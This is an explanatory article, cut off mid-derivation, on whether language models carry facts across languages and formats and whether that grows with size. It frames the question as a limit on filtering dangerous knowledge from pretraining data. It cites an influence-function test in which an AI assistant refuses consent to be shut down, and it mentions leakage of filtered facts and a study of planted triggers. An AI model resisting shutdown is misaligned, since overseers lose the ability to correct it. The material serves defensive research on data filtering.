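# Does a language model that reads a fact in one language or format know it in all of them, and does this grow with model size?

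## What is claimed, and why does it matter for filtering?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It learns most of its facts from its training text, which includes a lot of English prose, along with tables, lists, computer code and prose in dozens of other languages. Researchers who study knowledge transfer ask whether a model that learned a fact in one language or format can state it in another. For example, can it answer a question in Korean if its training text gave the answer only in German? They also ask whether larger models do this more often.

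Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, want models to transfer more knowledge between languages, because speakers of languages with little presence on the web would then have fairer access to the world's knowledge. But developers who filter dangerous material out of training data have reason to want less transfer. If knowledge transfers easily between languages and formats, removing a dangerous laboratory method from English web pages may achieve very little when the method remains in a Turkish forum post or a spreadsheet.

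### How a model comes to hold a fact

In *Large Language Models explained briefly*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) ask the reader to imagine a film script with an AI assistant's reply torn off, and a machine that can suggest a sensible next word for any text. The reader could fill in the missing reply one word at a time by repeatedly feeding the script to the machine and adding the word it suggests to the end.

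A model acquires this skill in pretraining, the first stage of its training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. When the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from tens of millions in a small research model to hundreds of billions or more in the largest commercial models.

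If a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it has presumably stored a link between the man and the sport somewhere among its parameters, as *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) points out. The link is not stored as a sentence that someone could find by opening the model. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2026) formally describes a set of *F* facts as keys *k*₁ to *k*<sub>F</sub>, values *v*₁ to *v*<sub>F</sub>, and a mapping *f* that assigns a value to each key. Keys and values are lists of numbers that stand for things, so in a set of facts about capitals, the key for France leads to the value for Paris. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) summarises work that ties particular facts to "knowledge neurons" and traces their recall to the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position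 in the text separately.

In this picture, whether a fact transfers between languages depends on the keys. A German question and a Korean question about the same fact enter the model as different strings of characters. If the model turns both into the same key, one stored link serves both languages. Otherwise, having read the fact in German doesn't help the model answer the Korean question, unless it in effect translates before looking the fact up. Goldman and colleagues also consider this possibility.

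Larger models can also hold more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. A larger model will therefore tend to learn more facts from German text, even if it is no better at transferring them to Korean.

All of this concerns what *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls parametric memory, the facts that a model can produce from its parameters alone. Researchers test it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or a search engine. Filtering training data affects only this memory, so a model can still use a removed document if a user pastes it into the conversation.

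### One fact in several forms

Goldman and colleagues discuss closed-book questions such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister. German websites mention this often, and German was the only one of the benchmark's twelve languages with a Wikipedia article about him.

The form of a fact is the language, wording or format in which it is written. The fact that Tobias Meister is Brad Pitt's German dubbing voice appears in several forms. Kühl Management's *Vita Tobias Meister*, a short biography in German prose, calls him the "deutsche Stimme von Brad Pitt" (German voice of Brad Pitt). The English page *Brad Pitt* on the website Stimmgerecht has a labelled entry, with "Dubbing voice" on one line and Meister's name on the next. Anime News Network's *Tobias MEISTER*, an English list of his roles, pairs him with characters, including Detective David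 Mills in *Se7en* and Heinrich Harrer in *Seven Years in Tibet*. Pitt played both men, so these entries give much of the same information without naming him.

The model read this fact in German, so German is the source language. Any other language in which someone asks about it, such as Korean, is a target language. Transfer means answering correctly in one language or format *because* the fact was learned in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a shorter account of the same benchmark, points out that people can generally express what they know in every language they speak.

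Most of the difficulty in this field lies in establishing the "because" in that definition. A model that names Meister in English may have transferred the fact from German or may have read the Stimmgerecht page, and its answer is the same either way. Goldman and colleagues assume that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a topic, text in that language seldom mentions it. This is reasonable, but the English pages about Meister show that a fact recorded mainly in German can still appear in English.

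Knowledge transfer also differs from skill transfer. A model that learns to summarise from English examples and then summarises Indonesian articles has carried over a skill, but not necessarily any facts. This kind of transfer does little to undermine a filter for dangerous facts.

### What a filter does, and what it misses

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wanted a model that could not name the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German. The developer could train the finished model to refuse the question, but users can often prompt a model into answering anyway, and anyone who has downloaded its weights can retrain it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The developer could instead remove text containing the fact from the training data before pretraining.

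A pretraining set contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read. The developer therefore trains a classifier, a small model that takes little compute to run, on examples that people or a stronger model have labelled. The classifier scores each document by how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Some developers first search for keywords, so that the classifier has to examine only suspicious documents, as in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

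Such a filter can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or let through an unwanted one (a false negative). A false negative that states the unwanted fact is a missed copy. Filter recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision, a trade-off that Rathi and Radford (2026) discuss at length in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) consider it inevitable that a developer must either accept some false negatives or give up text that would have made the model more useful.

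A filter's overall recall can hide poor recall on less common forms of a fact. Suppose a thousand documents state that Meister dubs Pitt, 900 of them in German prose and 100 in other forms, and the filter catches 99% of the prose and 40% of the rest. It removes 891 + 40 = 931 documents, a recall of 93.1%, and misses 69. Sixty of those 69 are in the other forms, which made up only a tenth of the documents. This could happen because a list of German keywords finds nothing in an English table, and a classifier trained on whole paragraphs has little context in a line that reads "Det. David Mills in 'Se7en' (German)".

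### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about this runs as follows.

1. Filters miss some copies of a fact, and they miss more in forms that their builders check less.
2. A model can learn the fact from the copies that remain.
3. Having learned it in one form, the model can use it in others.
4. Larger models do both of these things better: they learn from what remains, and they carry it over.

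A filter therefore has to remove the fact from translations, tables, code and any other form as thoroughly as from ordinary prose.

Parts of this argument are common in the literature on filtering. Shilov and colleagues warn that as larger models become more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example, even small amounts of mislabelled text could give rise to dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford raise the same concern. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. These statements are about how much text gets through the filter. Premise 3 adds a concern about the language or format of that text. Most of the research relevant to this concern comes from people who were trying to make models more useful in more languages.

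Testing premise 1 doesn't require training a language model. An auditor can collect unwanted documents in several languages and formats, run the filter on them, and compare its recall for each language and format. Casper and colleagues list the "massively multilingual nature of internet text" among the things that make curation hard. This makes the premise plausible, but measuring the size of the problem requires counting the documents the filter misses.

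Testing premise 2 does require training runs. Experimenters have to leave a known number of copies in the data, train a model on it, and then ask closed-book questions in the same form as those copies. Studying a finished commercial model is a poor substitute, since outsiders rarely know what it was trained on. *DETER* (2026), which presents a method for actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, notes that a model can still learn normally from documents the filter misses, and leaves open how sensitive the method is to subtopics the filter overlooks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge, unlike a general tendency such as toxicity, comes from a small subset of training documents. They take this as a reason for optimism about filtering, since there is less to catch. But if few documents carry a fact, each one the filter misses may have a larger effect.

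The evidence for premise 3 comes from three kinds of study. Benchmarks test finished models on facts that appear mainly in one language. They can cover many models with little effort, but researchers have to assume what those models read in training. Training experiments add or remove a fact in one form and test the model on it in another. This shows whether learning the fact in the first form causes the model to know it in the second, but the models are usually far smaller than commercial ones. Other studies look inside a model to see whether it represents the German and Korean versions of a fact alike. Shared representations make transfer possible, but a model may have them and still fail to answer.

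Testing Premise 4 requires models that differ only in size, but developers usually train larger models on more text. If a larger model names Meister in Korean, it may be better at using what it learned in German, or it may have been trained on more Korean. The premise also combines two abilities, learning a fact from few copies and using it in other languages or formats, which may not improve together.

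The conclusion depends less on premise 3 than it seems to. Even if transfer failed completely and the only copies about Meister that the filter missed were in German, an English speaker could use a translation tool to ask the question in German and read the answer. Transfer affects how easily people come across the knowledge by accident and whether the developer notices it. Without transfer, a developer who tested the model only in English would conclude that the filter had worked. Premise 4 also matters for testing, because developers can afford to try out a filter on small models. If premise 4 is true, a filter that seems to work on those models may fail in one a hundred times the size.

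### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject often slide between three claims: that transfer exists, that it grows with model size, and that one copy is enough.

A single well-controlled case would establish that transfer exists, such as a model that names Meister in Korean although its training data mentioned him only in German. That case would not show how often transfer happens, or for which facts and languages.

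To say that transfer grows with size is to make a comparison, and it can mean two things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model knows 100 facts from German text and can give 40 of them in Korean, while a larger one knows 300 and can give 120. The number of correct Korean answers has tripled. The share of known facts that carry over is 40% in both. For a fact that the model never read in Korean, and leaving lucky guesses aside, the two quantities fit together like this:

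P(correct in Korean) = P(learned from German) × P(carried over, given that it was learned)

Either factor can rise with model size. The product matters to anyone worried about a particular dangerous fact, regardless of which factor raises it. Only the second factor, the share, shows whether larger models store knowledge in a more language-independent way. Two people can therefore read the same results and disagree about whether transfer grows, because one is looking at the product and the other at the share.

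The claim that one copy is enough concerns quantity and is logically independent of the other two. A model might memorise a table after one reading but be able to repeat it only as a table, or it might carry facts easily between languages but only facts it has met hundreds of times. Benchmarks such as the one with the question about Brad Pitt are not designed to test how many copies a model needs. Goldman and colleagues assume that the models saw each fact several times in its source language, partly because developers tend to repeat Wikipedia in their training data. When a filter misses a copy, however, it has already removed most of the others, so a model could answer every question about Meister correctly in all twelve languages and still learn nothing from a single table that the filter missed.

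## What inside the models suggests that sharing grows with size?

The claim that larger models carry more from one language to another goes back to an experiment in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They estimated how much particular English passages in the training data contributed to what a model would write in Korean, rather than asking it questions in Korean and marking its answers.

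### How influence functions work

Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate how the likelihood of a trained model's completion of a prompt would have changed if one passage in the training data had counted slightly more. Retraining the model with an extra copy of the passage would measure this directly, but for a large model that costs millions of dollars each time. Influence functions don't require retraining.

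Write θ for the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, θ) for its loss on a passage *z*, a number that falls as the model predicts the passage better. Training looks for the parameters that minimise *J*(θ), the average loss over all passages. Now give one passage *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

∇*J*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0

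Here ∇, the gradient, lists the slope along each parameter. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the best parameters move as the passage gains weight:

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

*H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the movement small in sharply curved directions, because even a slight shift there would spoil the model's predictions on other passages.

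One step remains, from the parameters to the output. Let *f*(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion after the prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of the passage on the completion is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the passage's loss has a slope of −2, the curvature is 4 and *f* has a slope of 3. The influence is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. With a curvature of 40, the influence would be 0.15. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage would make the completion about 2.7 times as likely. Influences above 0.1 were rare in their largest model, and they conclude that many passages combined to produce the completions they examined.

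Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large language model. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Training also stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case *H* may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with a related matrix that always has one. They look only at the feed-forward layers, treat each layer as independent of the others, and build each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. They still need a gradient for every passage they examine, and computing gradients for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining. They scanned at least 10 million passages and probably missed some that were more influential than those they found.

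These shortcuts also change what the method measures. It estimates how the finished model would shift if someone nudged it towards the passage while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly. If a large reorganisation midway through training leads a model to share knowledge between languages, this method would probably not detect it.

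### English passages and Korean prompts

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each test, or "query", was a prompt with a fixed completion. In the "shutdown" query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks if it consents to being shut down, and the assistant refuses. The "water" query was a simple factual completion.

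The passages that most influenced the "shutdown" query were very different in the smallest and largest models. For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew talk to Hal, the computer they are about to leave behind. For the smallest, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, shared little with the query except words such as "continue" and "existing".

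For the language test, the researchers took each model's ten most influential English passages for each of two English queries. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and computed how much the same passages influenced the translations. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and increased with model size. Korean and English share almost no strings of characters, so matching words can hardly explain the influence on the Korean completions.

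This is real evidence, but there is very little of it. There are only 160 influence values, from two queries, two languages, ten passages and four models. Half of them concern a conversation about being shut down, and only the other query, "water", involves a fact.

The choice of passages also complicates the comparison. The researchers picked them for their influence on the *English* query, so a small model's list contains passages that matched English words, and we wouldn't expect a text about bishops to affect a Korean conversation about shutting down an assistant. This is less of a problem for "water", because Grosse and colleagues found that even the smallest model's top passages for simple factual queries often contained the information needed. "Water" is therefore the better test of whether a fact carries over from one language to another, but it is a single case.

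The experiment also can't separate transfer from general competence in Korean. A small model that can barely write Korean may show no influence from English because it has no sensible Korean completion to strengthen. Influence also measures a change in probability, not whether the model would answer correctly. A passage could double the chance of the right Korean answer from one in a million to two in a million, and the model would still get the question wrong.

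The same work also found that a training passage's influence can depend on the order of its phrases, which is a reason for caution about how far any of these models carry a fact. The researchers invented a country and wrote training passages about its president, Zorald Pfaff. A passage that mentioned the office first and Pfaff second strongly influenced the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". When they reversed the order, most of the influence disappeared. The remaining influence came from the name alone, since deleting the office from the reversed passage made no difference. They found the same sensitivity to order in translations between English and Mandarin, at different model sizes. So even when influence carries over from English to Korean, it may not carry over between two English sentences with the same meaning.

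### Features that several languages have in common

Two years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared what is active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, when it processes the same text in different languages. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million units called features replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as smallness or an opening quotation mark in French.

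Researchers gave the model a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the process that they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym in French and in Chinese, although they had to set the features to six times their normal strength. This shows that the model uses these features to produce its answer, and that they aren't merely active at the same time.

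To compare model sizes, they collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with translations into French and Chinese, and measured for each pair of languages

overlap = (features active in both versions) ÷ (features active in either version)

If a paragraph activates 300 features in English and 300 in French, and 200 of these are the same, the overlap is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features near the start and end of the models were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared by several. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which use different scripts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared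 between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another.

The measurement doesn't establish that last step. A paragraph and its translation can activate the same features for "river", "bridge" and "old" even if the model has learned nothing about that particular bridge. The comparison also involves only two models, which may differ in training data as well as size. And the result depends on how finely the features divide up meaning, because one feature for "large" in any language produces more overlap than separate features for "large" in French and in Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues report that their approach gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

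Other comparisons mostly suggest that sharing grows with size too, though less strongly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined features related to toxic language in two Alibaba models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Overlap between languages was somewhat stronger and more stable in the larger model, but it varied between pairs of languages. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of hidden triggers planted in models, found no features shared by its French and German cases in a model with 1 billion parameters, but found some in 13 of the 27 layers of a model with 8 billion.

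Sharing probably depends on a model's family as well as its size. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's Gemma shared about 90% of its features across languages, while two models from Alibaba's Qwen family closely resembled each other. Researchers who compare only a few models could easily mistake differences between families for an effect of size.

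### Code and arithmetic

Models may also represent code and prose in similar ways. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model converts different kinds of input into one common space in its middle layers, does most of its processing there, and converts the result back at the end.

The first test used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a sentence and its translation had more similar internal representations than two unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The second test took the model's final step, which turns its internal state into a prediction of the next word, and applied it to earlier layers. When Meta's Llama-3 read Chinese text, its middle layers were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. Only the layers near the end were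 closer to the Chinese word.

Similarly, after a comma in a list of numbers in Python code, the middle layers of Llama-2 were close to the English word "and", which is how a person might continue such a list aloud. The researchers also used English words to change the code the model wrote. Python's `range` function accepts either an end point alone or a start and an end. When the researchers added the difference between the representations of "start" and "end" to the model's internal state, it wrote both a start and an end in up to 67% of 159 cases where the original program had only an end.

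A common space for code and prose makes it more plausible that a model could learn a fact from a code file and state it in a sentence. But knowing how a list continues is a skill rather than a fact, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether models transfer facts this way.

Their results also offer little support for growth with size, since they describe the language trends in models with 70 billion parameters as highly similar to those in models about a tenth as large. Perhaps sharing increases quickly among small models and then levels off, which would also fit the feature comparisons, but the methods are too different to be sure. Wu and colleagues did find that BLOOM, probably the weakest of their models, barely recognised the match between a sentence and a formal description of its meaning. However, BLOOM was about the same size as the others and had an older design and less training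 data.

A model's shared representations needn't be based on English. BLOOM was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, and its middle layers showed no clear preference for any of them, but translations still had similar representations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which varied the proportion of English in the training data, also found that common representations form without a dominant language.

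### Models that read only one language

A model trained on German and Korean might represent both in a similar way because it learned them together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by comparing models that had each read a single language. The main set had nine models, one per language, each with 125 million parameters. Checks found at most 0.1% English in the training text of the eight non-English models.

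They gave translated sentences to pairs of these models and checked whether sentences that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score across 36 language pairs was 0.78, and it fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the translations no longer lined up. They then used some of the translated sentences to fit a single rotation that turns one model's representations into another's. With the rotation, they could find the correct translation of a new sentence 88.7% of the time, but they almost never could without it.

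The most demanding test involved facts about capital cities. Zhou and colleagues ran the English model on a prompt about one country, copied its internal state at the country's name, rotated it, and inserted it into a German model that was processing a prompt about a different country. This raised the probability that the German model gave to the first country's capital in 85% of cases. Inserting a state from the German model itself raised it in 98% of cases, and inserting a random state raised it in about 50%. The success rate across five target languages was 66–85%. These figures count any increase in probability, however small, so they don't show how often the German model named the capital.

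The match between languages grew closer as training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. But the models with the least text also had fewer parameters, 39 million against 125 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The largest models Zhou and colleagues tested were five from different research groups, each with roughly a billion parameters. They scored 0.71 on average, against 0.18 for shuffled sentences. Their average was slightly lower than the smaller models' score, although these five covered different languages and had less in common in their design.

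This experiment shows why similar representations don't imply transfer. A model that has read only German may arrange its concepts much as an English model does, but it cannot know a fact that appeared only in the English model's training text. The two models had to learn the capitals separately, and the researchers had to move the internal state between them.

### From a common representation to a common fact

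A single model trained on German and Korean has an advantage in sharing facts between them because it uses the same parameters for both, and similar representations could lead a question in either language to the same stored fact. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely answer consistently across languages when names and other entities do not match up between them.

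But a model can still fail to carry a fact from one language to another. The tests described above average over ordinary sentences or use very common concepts, such as smallness and opposites, which every language has plenty of text about. A German voice actor may appear so rarely in Korean text that the model never learns to connect his name in Korean script with the one it read in German. Even when the model finds the right fact, it has to express it in the target language, and its last layers are largely specific to each language. In one example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model retrieved "London" internally but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres". Grosse and colleagues' results are also in some tension with the idea of a common store in the middle layers, because for simple factual completions like "water", the influence of training passages was concentrated in the *upper* layers.

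In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested whether making representations more similar increases transfer. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They varied only the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. One tokenizer had to spread its vocabulary of 64,000 pieces over 419 languages, so it cut most text into short fragments. Another covered only the five languages in the study, and models using it represented translations much more similarly in their early and middle layers.

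They measured transfer by testing whether a model predicted text in its other language better when English was added to its training data than when it read the same amount of that language alone. On average, adding English slightly hurt prediction, by 0.19% with the 419-language vocabulary and 0.68% with the five-language one, and the difference between the two was well within the noise. Representations had become more similar, but transfer had not improved.

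But this measure covers all text, and facts are only a small part of what makes text predictable. When von Rad and colleagues disabled the neurons that mattered most for a known fact in one language, they found that the two languages relied more on the same neurons in models with the better vocabulary. So the models may have shared more factual knowledge without this showing up in their overall predictions. All 39 models were the same size, so the experiment leaves open whether larger ones would benefit more from similar representations. *ATLAS* (2025) found that larger models benefit more from training text in other languages, but it too measured how well they predict text and did not test them on facts.

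## Do larger models answer better in languages the fact was not written in?

Asking models of different sizes about facts they probably read in only one language tests transfer more directly than looking at shared features or text prediction. Larger models nearly always answer more of these questions correctly in the other languages. It is harder to establish whether they also transfer a larger *share* of the facts they know, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure that share.

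### Facts from a single Wikipedia

ECLeKTic, the benchmark with the question about Brad Pitt's dubbing actor, has 384 questions, each based on a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of the benchmark's 12 languages. Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 such articles per language from the July 2023 version of Wikipedia, each with at least 200 characters and at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed questions about science and other general knowledge, and added context that a foreign reader would need. For example, a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" now specifies the Israeli version. After translation and another round of human checks, every question existed in all 12 languages, for a total of 4,608 versions.

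One question concerns the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from eastern Java that has an article only in the Indonesian Wikipedia. In their shorter account, Goldman and colleagues describe how a model may correctly date the inscription to 1269 when asked in Indonesian but fail to do so in German or Chinese.

ECLeKTic assumes that a language without a Wikipedia article on a topic has little other text about it. This assumption is more of a problem for comparing model sizes than for judging a single model, because a large model might retain a fact from one stray English page, such as the Stimmgerecht entry on Brad Pitt, while a small model probably will not. The large model would then answer correctly in English without any transfer, so accuracy in English would grow with size even if transfer did not.

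*MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that models generally answered questions about local topics better in the local language than in English, although English is usually their strongest language. This suggests that transfer is poor across models. But without the training data, nobody can conclusively say that one model transfers better than another, because a model that seems to transfer better may have been trained on more English text about those topics.

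Goldman and colleagues use two measures. For each pair of source and target language, they count the questions that a model answers correctly in both:

overall success = (correct in both languages) ÷ (all questions)

transfer score = (correct in both languages) ÷ (correct in the source language)

Overall success therefore equals source-language accuracy multiplied by the transfer score. A model that answers few questions correctly in the source language can still have a high transfer score if it answers those same questions correctly in every other language.

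Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models in the original test, had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters had 2.8% and 23.5%. Dividing overall success by the transfer score shows that Gemini recalled about 64% of the facts in their source language and Qwen about 12%. Gemini's overall success was about 15 times as high because it recalled over five times as many facts in the source language and transferred nearly three times the share of them to other languages. But the two models come from different companies and had different training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

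For a fairer comparison, Goldman and colleagues tested all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The transfer score and overall success both rose quickly up to 14 billion. From there to the largest size, the transfer score rose by only about 7 percentage points, while overall success kept improving with almost every increase in size. The researchers conclude that the largest models do better mostly because they can retrieve more facts in the source language.

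Performance still improved by 7 points, and the evidence for levelling off comes from only three model sizes (14, 32 and about 70 billion parameters). The pattern at least fits the distinction between a rising product and a nearly constant share.

The eight models ranked in almost the same order on less obscure questions. Goldman and colleagues made a second set of 964 questions from widely read articles, and asked each question only in languages whose Wikipedia had no article on the topic. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score on this set was 67.8%.

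### Facts that the models could not have read before

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, avoided uncertainty about the training data by supplying the facts themselves. They collected 80 films, music releases and sports matches from 2025, all dated at least six months after the models' training data ended. They also asked each model for a short summary of every item and dropped any that it recognised.

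The researchers then trained each model further on documents in one language, using the same next-word objective as before, which is called continued pretraining. Afterwards they tested it with multiple-choice questions in that language and in four others. The 395 questions were in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. One was to pick, from four options, the final score of a baseball game between the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Toronto Blue Jays on 9 August 2025.

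In the main comparison of six similarly sized models, the average transfer score ranged from 57% for OLMo 2 7B to 75% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored only 23.5% on ECLeKTic. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap between Qwen's two scores. LiveCLKTBench used fresh facts and fewer languages, and its questions had four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time.

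Within each family, larger models scored higher than smaller ones on both overall success and transfer, but the improvement shrank as the models grew. Size helped most with films and sports. Scores for music were already high in small models and changed little with size.

This is better evidence than ECLeKTic offers that larger models transfer more, because the researchers know which language the model learned the facts from. But guessing could produce some of the increase. Suppose a small model learns 20 facts out of 100 and guesses the other 80, getting 20 of them right, for 40 correct answers in the source language. If all the learned facts transfer and a quarter of the lucky guesses succeed again in the target language, the model gets 25 of those 40 right, a transfer score of 62.5%. A larger model that learns 60 facts and guesses 10 more correctly gets 70 right in the source language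 and 62.5 of those 70 in the target language, or 89%. The score rises by more than 26 points even though both models transfer every fact they learned.

In practice, guesses in different languages are probably not independent, since a model that guesses an answer in French may guess the same answer in Spanish. That makes the size of the distortion hard to estimate, but it will usually favour the model that learned more.

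### Accuracy and consistency

Other researchers measure consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) compares three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion. Each model ranked the options of multiple-choice questions by probability. The paper measures how well a model's rankings in any two languages agree using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

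The larger models were more accurate, but the share of their correct answers that were also correct in another language rose little compared with accuracy.

Lim and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that the middle layers were closer to the English wording of the answers in smaller models, but closer to the wording in the language of the question in larger ones. They think that larger models have enough capacity to encode and retrieve knowledge in each language separately. This seems to conflict with the growth in shared features that Lindsey and colleagues reported, though the two studies measure different things, and French and Chinese could share features that don't resemble English words. But Lim and colleagues also found that the internal states of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma grouped by language through much of the network, while those of the 9-billion version mostly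 lined up across languages in the middle layers, so the difference in method may not fully explain the conflict.

Their tests are only loosely about transferring facts, though. One was a reading test that supplied the passage needed to answer, another tested common sense, and the third covered school and university subjects that people write about in many languages.

Results from other studies of consistency are mixed. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tested 30 models in six languages, larger models were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) also found that scale brought limited gains in consistency. By contrast, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* reports that consistency rose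 from 0.35 to 0.64 between Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. In *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, more accurate models tended to be more consistent, although on two difficult tests OpenAI's GPT-4o was much more accurate than the Gemma models but less consistent.

Some link between accuracy and consistency is unavoidable. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in German and 95% in Korean, it must answer at least 90% correctly in both. If it answers 30% correctly in each, the two sets need not overlap. A model can therefore become more consistent by learning more in each language separately, without transferring any facts between them.

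### Why the usual measures mislead

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, raise a related objection to all the common measures of transfer. They tested 20 models from five families on ECLeKTic and on two benchmarks that depend more on skill, MGSMv2 (250 school mathematics problems) and MMLU-ProX-Lite (588 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). For these two, they treated English as the source language.

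On all three benchmarks, target accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly in the target language) rose almost linearly with source-language accuracy, and a linear fit explained over 94% of the variation between models. Anything that makes a model better in the source language can be expected to raise its target accuracy too, so a rise in target accuracy alone doesn't show that transfer has improved.

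The cross-lingual gap, which is accuracy in the source language minus accuracy in the target language, can make transfer look worse in larger models even when they answer better in the target languages. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 27 billion parameters, target accuracy on MMLU-ProX-Lite rose from 14.2% to 39.4%, but the gap also grew, from 2.7 to 6.4 points. The gap can't exceed accuracy in the source language, so a model that answers few questions correctly in English can't have a large gap.

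The transfer score seems to avoid both problems, because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly in the source language. Bajpai and colleagues object that a model's knowledge of a fact is rarely all or nothing. They asked each question ten times and call the share of correct attempts the pass rate, so a model that is right three times has a pass rate of 0.3.

Let *s* be the pass rate in the source language, and *g*(*s*) the average pass rate in the target language for questions with that *s*. Let *p*(*s*) describe how common such questions are. On a single attempt in each language, the chance of a correct source answer is *s*, and the chance of being correct in both is *s* × *g*(*s*). Adding up over all questions, with integrals from 0 to 1, gives

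transfer score = ∫ *s* *g*(*s*) *p*(*s*) d*s* ÷ ∫ *s* *p*(*s*) d*s*

Now take a model with perfect transfer, which answers every question equally well in both languages, so that *g*(*s*) = *s*. Suppose also that its pass rates are uniform, with as many questions near 0.1 as near 0.5 or 0.9. Then *p*(*s*) = 1 and

transfer score = ∫ *s*² d*s* ÷ ∫ *s* d*s* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

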